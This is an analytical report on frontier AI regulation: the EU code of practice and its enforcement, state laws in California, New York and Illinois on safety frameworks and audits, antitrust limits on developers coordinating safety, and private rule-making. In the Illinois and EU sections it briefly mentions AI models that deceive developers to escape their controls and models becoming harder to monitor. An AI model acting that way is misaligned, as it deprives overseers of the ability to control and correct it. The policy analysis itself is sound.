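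A negotiated text also needs someone to interpret it. Commitment 8 of the code asks signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also asks them to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. More than a year after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted the commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, by the ordinary meaning of its words, their context and their purpose, and added a checklist. Documents like this one, written after the experts and companies finished negotiating, may decide much of what the code requires.

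### What a company gains by signing

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The legal duty applies whether or not a company signs the code, so Article 55 binds Meta, which refused, as much as Google, which signed. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, whereas a company that hasn't signed has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. xAI has the advantages of a signatory on safety, but has to prove in some other way that it meets its duties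 on copyright and transparency.

This arrangement deals with holdouts better than West Basin's interim agreement did. A developer that declines to sign the EU code still has to test its models, whereas the city of Hawthorne could decline to sign the West Basin agreement and keep pumping more water each year.

Some critics thought the industry had too much influence over the code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the separate workshops had given model providers privileged access to the drafters. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected instead that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed the code but warned that it and the Act could slow the development of AI in Europe.

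Both complaints may be partly true, since access to the drafters does not guarantee a company the text it wants. Letting companies set their own risk levels resembles what they were already doing in their voluntary frameworks. Requiring outside evaluators goes further, because companies had previously arranged outside testing as they saw fit. It is hard to tell from the final text how much the workshops contributed to either result.

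### Enforcement since August 2026

The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that the AI Office can demand technical documents and order a company to correct a problem. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

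The AI Office can get information from sources other than the companies it oversees. It is supported by a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can also report its provider. They may notice problems early, though some will hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

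The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. The earlier date seems more likely because August 29 was a Saturday.

One set of requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The second set is encouraging for companies that comply, because the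 AI Office pursued those that had ignored it.

A request for information is an early step. It must state that the company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. In November the Commission was still asking questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

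In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without it, the Commission could struggle to tell which companies to fine.

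Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organize an earlier letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also has reasons to hesitate. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Most of the companies the AI Office supervises for systemic risk are American. The office's discretion over whether to open a case may therefore matter more than anything in the code.

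### Making companies keep to their own frameworks

California's approach needed no negotiated text. Anthropic had published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to what its models could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. These usually name the dangerous abilities a company tests for, the results that would worry it, and the safeguards it would then add.

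California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a panel of experts for advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the act's new disclosure and reporting duties and its protections for employees who reveal catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed and said it would formalize practices the company and its main rivals already followed.

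Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the central duty, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The framework must cover subjects such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the company fails to comply with its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

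The words "comply with" turned a voluntary promise into a duty, but the company still decides what to promise in its framework. It has to describe how it sets thresholds, but the law does not set them. It can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine breaks the law, even though it runs more tests than a rival that obeys the law by promising three and running all of them. Companies therefore have some reason to promise less, or to use words such as "appropriate" that make a promise difficult to breach.

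The state has some protection against this. The frameworks are public, so customers, journalists and rivals can compare them, and a conspicuously weak one may embarrass its author. Wildeford has pointed out that a court could also consider what other developers do when deciding whether a company was negligent. But the law doesn't let an official reject a framework for being too weak.

The framework must also describe how the company approaches "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A forum's norm could therefore gain legal force in California without further legislation. Suppose the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI agreed on a month of testing, and developers A and B each wrote this into their frameworks. The attorney general could then penalize either developer for releasing early. Developer C, which stayed out of the agreement, would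 have to explain its approach to industry standards but would not have to adopt this one. A could also end its legal duty to follow the agreement by amending its framework.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on January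 1, 2027.

Only the RAISE Act's ban would have let a court judge whether a model was safe enough to release. Without it, New York mostly checks whether companies do what they said they would do. That is easier to enforce, because an official can compare a company's conduct with a document without settling an unresolved scientific question. But it also leaves the hardest decision, whether a model is safe enough to release, with the developer.

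### Annual audits in Illinois

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, and the first to require an annual independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with California's and New York's laws and parts of EU law, which it says rely mainly on developers' disclosures about themselves.

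The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, mostly follows California's model, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same duty to write, publish and follow a framework. From January 1, 2028, it also requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.

The law is meant to prevent the conflict of interest that arose when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read those versions on site and take no notes away. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from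 the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

These rules stop a developer from paying for a favorable result, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch the next year. Illinois has not adopted the remedy discussed earlier, in which a government assigns auditors to companies.

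The auditor also has a narrow task. It has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, but it doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough. The law calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed most such standards for financial records, and there is little agreement about how to audit an AI company's safety work. An industry forum that wrote the first widely accepted method could shape these audits considerably.

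Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, before the framework and audit duties begin.

Some of the law's definitions are too narrow to cover events that regulators might want to hear about. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but loss of control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion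 in property damage. The July attack on Hugging Face might not have met any of these conditions. The European Commission, by contrast, has asked OpenAI about its incidents without having to show that anyone was hurt.

SB 315 also allows for a future federal system. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document has equivalent rules on incidents and audits, the state can designate it. A developer can then choose to follow it instead of the Illinois rules, and breaking the federal rules would count as breaking the Illinois law. Even a guidance document, which is usually not binding, could become enforceable against a company that had chosen it, at least until the company reversed that choice.

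Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate nationwide and the laws are largely alike. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine seems more accurate about frameworks, since one document could probably satisfy all three states. For audits and incident reports, companies will have to follow the strictest state, currently Illinois.

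### California's voluntary verifiers

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, SB 813, changed so much in the legislature that descriptions of its early versions are misleading.

California's SB 813, as written in 2025, would have let private organizations certify AI models. They would have had to submit a risk-reduction plan, which the attorney general could accept or refuse but, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, could not modify. If a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could rebut this, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source.

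That version would have given private bodies considerable power. A developer could have obtained a certificate from the most lenient organization and then used it against people its model had harmed. By January 2026 the legislature had replaced this scheme with a state commission that would designate the verifiers. A later version, analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included the commission and an "advanced safety standard" for assessing models, but neither provision survived.

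The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. To do so, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is close to a forum inside the government, except that the agency makes the final decision and reports the groups' findings to the legislature.

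The law does not require developers to use a verifier, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can show it to the jury and the injured person can argue that it was poor. This protects developers much less than the presumption in the first version of the bill, so they have less reason to pay for an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

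The second law, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), sets compulsory rules for auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. An auditor may not review its own earlier work for a client, or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the client within the past 12 months. Its staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The auditor must state what it could not examine and keep its records for ten years. If it breaks the rules, the agency can refer the case to the attorney general and, after giving the auditor a chance to respond, remove it from the registry. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

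AB 1405 directs auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, and SB 813 directs the agency to consider standards from industry and from standards bodies. The two states' laws are currently poorly coordinated. Illinois will require audits from 2028 without a registry of auditors, and California will register auditors from 2029 without requiring frontier developers to hire one.

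### What happens to a developer that skips a test

Developer A promises in its published framework that before each release, outside biologists will spend two weeks checking whether the new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer is behind schedule, so it releases the model without this test. The table compares the laws that might apply.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
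|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What goes in** | A text by independent experts, after talks with companies and others | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework and an auditor's report | Criteria for verifiers, which the state develops with working groups |
| **What gives it force** | The AI Act, with the code as one way to show compliance | A statutory duty to follow the framework | The same duty, plus a compulsory audit | Compulsory registration for auditors, nothing compulsory for developers |
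| **Maximum cost of a breach** | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and removal from the market | $1 million per violation in California, $1 million and then $3 million in New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Removal from the registry, for an auditor |
| **Who has most discretion** | The Commission | The developer | The developer, then its auditor | The state agency and the verifiers |

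In the EU, the AI Office could demand A's test records and evaluate the model itself. If A signed the code, it promised to carry out its own framework, so the missing test would be evidence against it. The offense would still be a breach of Article 55, and A could argue that its other tests were good enough. If A did not sign, it could make the same argument but would have to justify its whole method. The Commission could do nothing, ask for the test, restrict the model or impose a fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million.

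California's attorney general would have a simpler case, because A promised the test and did not run it. The state would not need to prove that the model was dangerous. If A also claimed in its published report that it had run the test, that false statement could be a second violation. The state would first have to learn of the omission, perhaps from a careful reader who notices that the report contains no results from the biologists, or from an employee. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", there might be no broken promise to find.

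A could avoid the problem by changing its framework before the release. Under the statute's text, it could remove the biologists' test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its justification within the following month. This would not protect it in the EU, where Article 55 would still require an adequate evaluation.

In Illinois from 2028, the auditor should find the missing test even if nobody complains, and A would have to publish the finding, with any permitted redactions. Because audits are annual, the finding could come many months after the release, and the auditor has no power to withdraw the model. Under SB 813, A would face no penalty for skipping the test. If the model later harmed someone, A could use a favorable audit in its defense, and the injured person could cite the broken promise.

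The American fines are probably too small to deter A by themselves. The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in about $42 million a month. If a two-week head start is worth more than $1 million to that company, paying the fine is cheaper than running the test. For A, even a 1 percent chance of the maximum EU fine would cost an expected €6 million, several times more than a guaranteed penalty in California.

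Beyond the fine, a published finding that A skipped a biological safety test could drive away customers, strengthen lawsuits against A and lead legislators to pass a harsher law. These effects are hard to estimate. They also depend on people hearing about the violation, which is the best argument for Illinois's audits.

### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing program at the Department of Energy. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill gives industry forums no formal role. Soares reports that after the July attack, some lawmakers also proposed that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. A federal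 law could override the state laws. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

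## Legal limits on rule-making by competitors

California's law requires large developers to explain how they approach industry standards, and Illinois's auditors will need standards to work from. The companies most likely to write those standards compete with one another. In the United States, antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and the Constitution restricts how much public power Congress can give to a private body. A supervising agency can solve much of both problems, but only if it actually reviews the forum's decisions.

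### Agreeing on tests and agreeing to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering their benefits. Courts usually judge product standards more leniently, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, the companies can respond by showing that it also benefits competition, and the court considers whether a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

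Suppose developers A and B agree to run the same biological tests before each release. Either can still hire more testers, finish early and reach customers first. If they agree instead that neither will release a model before March, they have stopped competing to be first, and a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output. A rule that requires a month of testing falls between these two cases. It is easier to defend if the tests take a month than if a company could finish them in a week and then had to wait.

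Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that plaintiffs could describe a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers increased this risk by talking about slowing down. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he says they could have emphasized joint work on safety protocols and presented slower releases as only a consequence of it. But David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output, and that the law allows restrictions that support a legitimate joint project.

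A 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, makes Lawrence's argument harder to win. The society barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and claimed that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. Developers who argue that racing makes AI unsafe are making nearly the same defense. They would do better to argue that common tests help customers compare products, which benefits competition. It is disputed whether a court could also count a lower risk of disaster in their favor.

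Courts also look at what happens to a company that doesn't meet the standard. In *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a maker of oil-well equipment sued a trade association for delaying certification of its product without good reason. The manufacturer lost, largely because buyers remained free to use uncertified equipment. An AI forum that awarded a seal of approval would be in a similar position. Its legal risk would be much greater if members that run cloud services agreed not to host models without the seal.

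### How steel companies packed a safety vote

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code. State and local governments routinely adopt the code as law, and many insurers and inspectors reject products that fall outside it. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings, but not the plastic conduit that a company called Indian Head had begun to sell. Plastic conduit was cheaper to install and easier to bend, but there was scientific reason to worry that it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

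One of the association's expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, which then needed only a majority vote at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and agreed to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) describes how the steel companies recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied, including the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on memberships and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the documents they needed to follow the discussion. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

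Indian Head sued, and the jury found that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. Appeals judge Lumbard put the award at $3.8 million "before trebling"; antitrust law would triple it to $11.4 million. The trial judge threw out the verdict, comparing the association to a legislature. The Supreme Court had held in *Noerr* (1961) that companies may jointly lobby the government, even for laws that hurt their competitors.

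The appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. The association was a private body whose members had economic reasons to exclude rivals, and the governments that copied its code had not given it lawmaking power. Obeying the association's rules was no defense for Allied, because those rules had not stopped interested companies from controlling the vote. The government explained in its brief that Allied could instead have given the association accurate technical evidence about its rival's product, which companies can generally do without risking antitrust liability.

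The same reasoning would apply to an AI forum that voted to exclude open-weight models. Its members could present evidence that users can remove a model's safeguards, but they could not safely recruit friendly voters to keep a rival out. They also could not defend the vote by pointing out that California or Illinois might later refer to the standard.

The decision did not settle whether a company can recover damages for sales it lost because governments had made a code law, since Indian Head sought damages only for the code's own effect in the market, such as lost sales to builders who followed it. In *Sessions Tank Liners v. Joor Manufacturing* (1994), a federal appeals court protected a company that had influenced a private fire code, because local officials' decisions had caused the harm to its competitor. Gellhorn, in *Standard-Setting*, complains that appeals courts often protect standard-setting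 that established companies control. A forum therefore clearly risks liability when its standard by itself excludes a rival, but the risk is less clear when the exclusion results from a government making the standard law.

### When government involvement protects a private rule

States can authorize private parties to restrict competition, but they must do more than enforce whatever the private parties decide. California once required wine producers to file their prices with the state and prohibited wholesalers from selling for less. In 1978 the state charged a distributor, Midcal Aluminum, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court set two conditions for immunity from antitrust law. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of allowing the restriction, and it must actively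 supervise the restriction.

California met the first condition but not the second. It could fine sellers and revoke their licenses, but it did not review whether the prices were reasonable. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak" over private price fixing. Public enforcement is therefore not enough to protect a forum. An attorney general who fines every company that breaks a forum's rule, without considering whether the rule is justified, would be doing roughly what California did when it enforced Gallo's prices.

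In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to a state agency. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists, elected by other dentists. When people without dental licenses began whitening teeth for less money, dentists complained, mostly about the low prices. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers to stop, many of which warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The newcomers left the market. The board cited public safety, but the Federal Trade Commission found plenty of evidence that the service was safe.

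The board was officially part of the state, but the Court looked at who controlled it. Practicing dentists did, so the board needed active supervision, which it didn't have. (Cities have to meet only the first condition.) The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the market. It must also actually decide whether to let the decision stand. In *FTC v. Ticor* (1992), title insurers had filed joint rates that took effect unless state officials objected, and the Court refused immunity because the officials had hardly looked at the rates.

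*Midcal* and the dental board case concern states. Congress can exempt a federally supervised body from antitrust law by statute, and courts sometimes infer an exemption when an agency's powers would clash with that law. In two stock exchange cases, the exemption depended on the agency's power to review the exchange's conduct. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had cut off a Texas dealer's wires to its members without a hearing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not review that decision, so antitrust law applied. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were exempt because the SEC had the power to review them and had used it.

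### An AI forum with and without a supervisor

As planned, SAFA would have no public supervisor, so its members would have no antitrust immunity for their agreements. They would have to defend each standard under the rule of reason. They could still lobby together for a law.

The government's encouragement would not protect competitors from antitrust liability either. The signers of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices said that federal officials had known about their conduct and approved it. The Court held that such approval gave no immunity unless Congress had authorized it.

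Existing statutes offer limited protection from antitrust liability. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a joint venture or standards body that notifies the government is judged under the rule of reason and is liable only for actual damages instead of triple. But the protection for a standards body does not extend to the companies taking part in it. The body must also have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal, so a forum controlled by three leading developers might not qualify.

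If a forum had a supervisor, its immunity would depend largely on how the law divided the work between them. Thomas's proposed self-regulatory organization would send its rules to a federal agency for approval, so its members would have a strong argument for immunity, and Congress could remove any doubt by stating the immunity in law. A state law that made SAFA's tests compulsory, including any future changes, would look more like California's wine law. California's SB 813 avoids this problem because a state agency sets the criteria itself.

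### What officials and companies said in 2026

In September, Amodei requested a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to KSL's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a much broader request, in which AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

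FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson and other officials doubted the need for an exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the job under President Biden, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

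Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which both antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. The jailbreaks that Frontier Model Forum members exchange closely resemble this kind of information. The resemblance is weaker for information about what an unreleased model can do, because it may help a rival plan its own release.

According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. The old guidelines might not have helped much, because their safe zone covered groups with up to 20 percent of a market, and the leading AI developers together probably have far more.

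Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption, though many wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly thinks companies have more room under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse, although they too want structured safety talks.

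The critics seem right about testing and security, where companies can already do a lot. The companies have a better case on pace, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop anyone else from suing. In September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and cite Amodei's essay and the other leaders' public replies on the same day. Public expressions of support are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, so the plaintiffs may need proof of private commitments. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, and damages could be large. If ten million subscribers each lost $5, the companies would owe $150 million after trebling.

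A government order would be legally safer than either a letter or a private pact. If Congress required a month of testing, A and B would be obeying a law and have no agreement to defend. They could even ask Congress together for that requirement.

European competition law makes a similar distinction. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows some that improve products and pass a fair share of the benefits to consumers. The Commission's 2023 guidelines favor standards that companies develop openly and remain free to ignore. The guidelines don't protect companies that agree to do no more than the law requires. In 2021 the Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion in total, according to Clubic, because they had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the rules required. AI companies that negotiated a common test under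 the EU code would therefore face much less legal risk than companies that agreed not to test any further.

### Private bodies and public power

Antitrust immunity would not settle whether Congress may give a forum power over companies that never joined it. The Supreme Court first struck down such an arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of most miners set maximum working hours for every mine. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests could conflict with those of the competitors they regulated.

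Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let local boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the law because the commission set the prices and the boards worked under it. The industry was probably just as knowledgeable about coal as in 1936, but a public body now had the final say.

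An industry vote can still decide whether a public rule takes effect. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a law that let federal tobacco inspection begin at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting approved. Congress had written the rule, so the growers were only accepting or rejecting it. Congress could likewise make a testing rule depend on developers' consent, as long as it wrote the rule itself.

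*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) tested the limits of a private body's power to punish. FINRA had accused Alpine, a small brokerage in Utah, of taking customers' money, partly through account fees of $5,000 a month. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop certain practices. While Alpine's internal appeal was pending, FINRA accused it of continuing those practices and started a faster proceeding to expel it. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business in the meantime.

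The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win on this point, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had passed. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA's whole system is lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

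Judges have disagreed more sharply about horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the supervision of the FTC. At first the FTC could reject the authority's rules for conflicting with the statute but could not rewrite them. In November 2022 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held this arrangement unconstitutional. Six weeks later Congress gave the FTC power to add to and modify the rules, much as the SEC can with FINRA's.

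That satisfied the judges on rule-making, but not on enforcement. In 2024 the New Orleans court held that the authority still had too much freedom to investigate people, bring charges and impose penalties before the FTC became involved. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St. Louis upheld the system, reasoning that the FTC could review penalties from scratch and could use its new rule-making power to control how the authority enforced its rules. The New Orleans judges disagreed, saying the FTC could not use that power to change how Congress had divided the work.

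In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the horseracing cases back to the appeals courts without deciding who was right, and told them to consider *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided. In that case a private company estimated the cost of a telephone subsidy program, and its figures took effect if the Federal Communications Commission did nothing for 14 days. The Court found no unlawful delegation because the company was subordinate to the commission, which had the final say. The ruling helps private bodies that give an agency advice or calculations, but it is less clear how much it helps those that investigate and punish people.

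### What the agency must be able to review

These cases suggest how Congress should divide decisions between an AI forum and its supervising agency. Not every court would require some of the stricter rules below, but they would make the law harder to overturn.

| The forum's decision | When the agency should review it | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules, including thresholds for blocking a model | Before they take effect, with power to reject or rewrite them | Settled that the agency needs the final say, disputed whether it must be able to rewrite |
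| Expelling a company or stopping it from doing business | Before the order takes effect | One appeals court's preliminary ruling |
| Fines | Before the company has to pay, looking at the facts afresh | Courts disagree about whether later review is enough |
| Opening an investigation or bringing charges | At any time, with power to stop the case | Disputed between appeals courts |
| Research, advice and voluntary tests | Not required by the Constitution | Settled, although antitrust law still applies |

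The power to rewrite rules could matter for an AI body modeled on NERC, because NERC's federal supervisor can order a new electricity standard but cannot edit one. That is more control than the FTC originally had over horse racing, but a challenger could still cite the 2022 decision against a similar AI law.

Thomas's fast track would let minor rule changes take effect before the agency reviewed them. After *Consumers' Research*, this is probably constitutional for small updates. A state that copied the fast track would have to be more careful, because *Ticor* shows that officials' silence does not count as active supervision under antitrust law.

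Stopping a dangerous model is harder, because the order cannot wait for a long review. The agency could issue the emergency order itself, based on the forum's evidence, or approve the forum's order within a day. Either way, it would need staff who could read the test results and reach their own conclusion that quickly.

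## Why companies join, comply or stay out

A forum that satisfies antitrust law and the Constitution still needs companies that want to join. Safety work costs money and delays products, so a profit-seeking company needs something in return. Economists who study voluntary environmental agreements have focused on one possible benefit, the chance to avoid a law that would cost the company more.

### Accepting a norm to avoid a law

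*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models bargaining between polluters and a regulator when a legislature may act if they fail to agree. In a simplified version, let *v* be the cost of following the voluntary norm, *r* the cost of following a regulation, and *p* the probability that the regulation comes if the company refuses the norm. A company that only wants to minimize its expected costs accepts the norm if *v* ≤ *p* × *r*.

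Suppose the norm costs a company $10 million, regulation would cost it $25 million, and the chance of regulation is 60 percent. Refusing the norm has an expected cost of $15 million (0.6 × 25), so the company accepts and expects to save $5 million. The break-even probability is 10 ÷ 25, or 40 percent. If an election lowers the chance of regulation to 30 percent, the expected cost of refusing falls to $7.5 million and the company leaves, even though neither the cost of the norm nor the danger has fallen.

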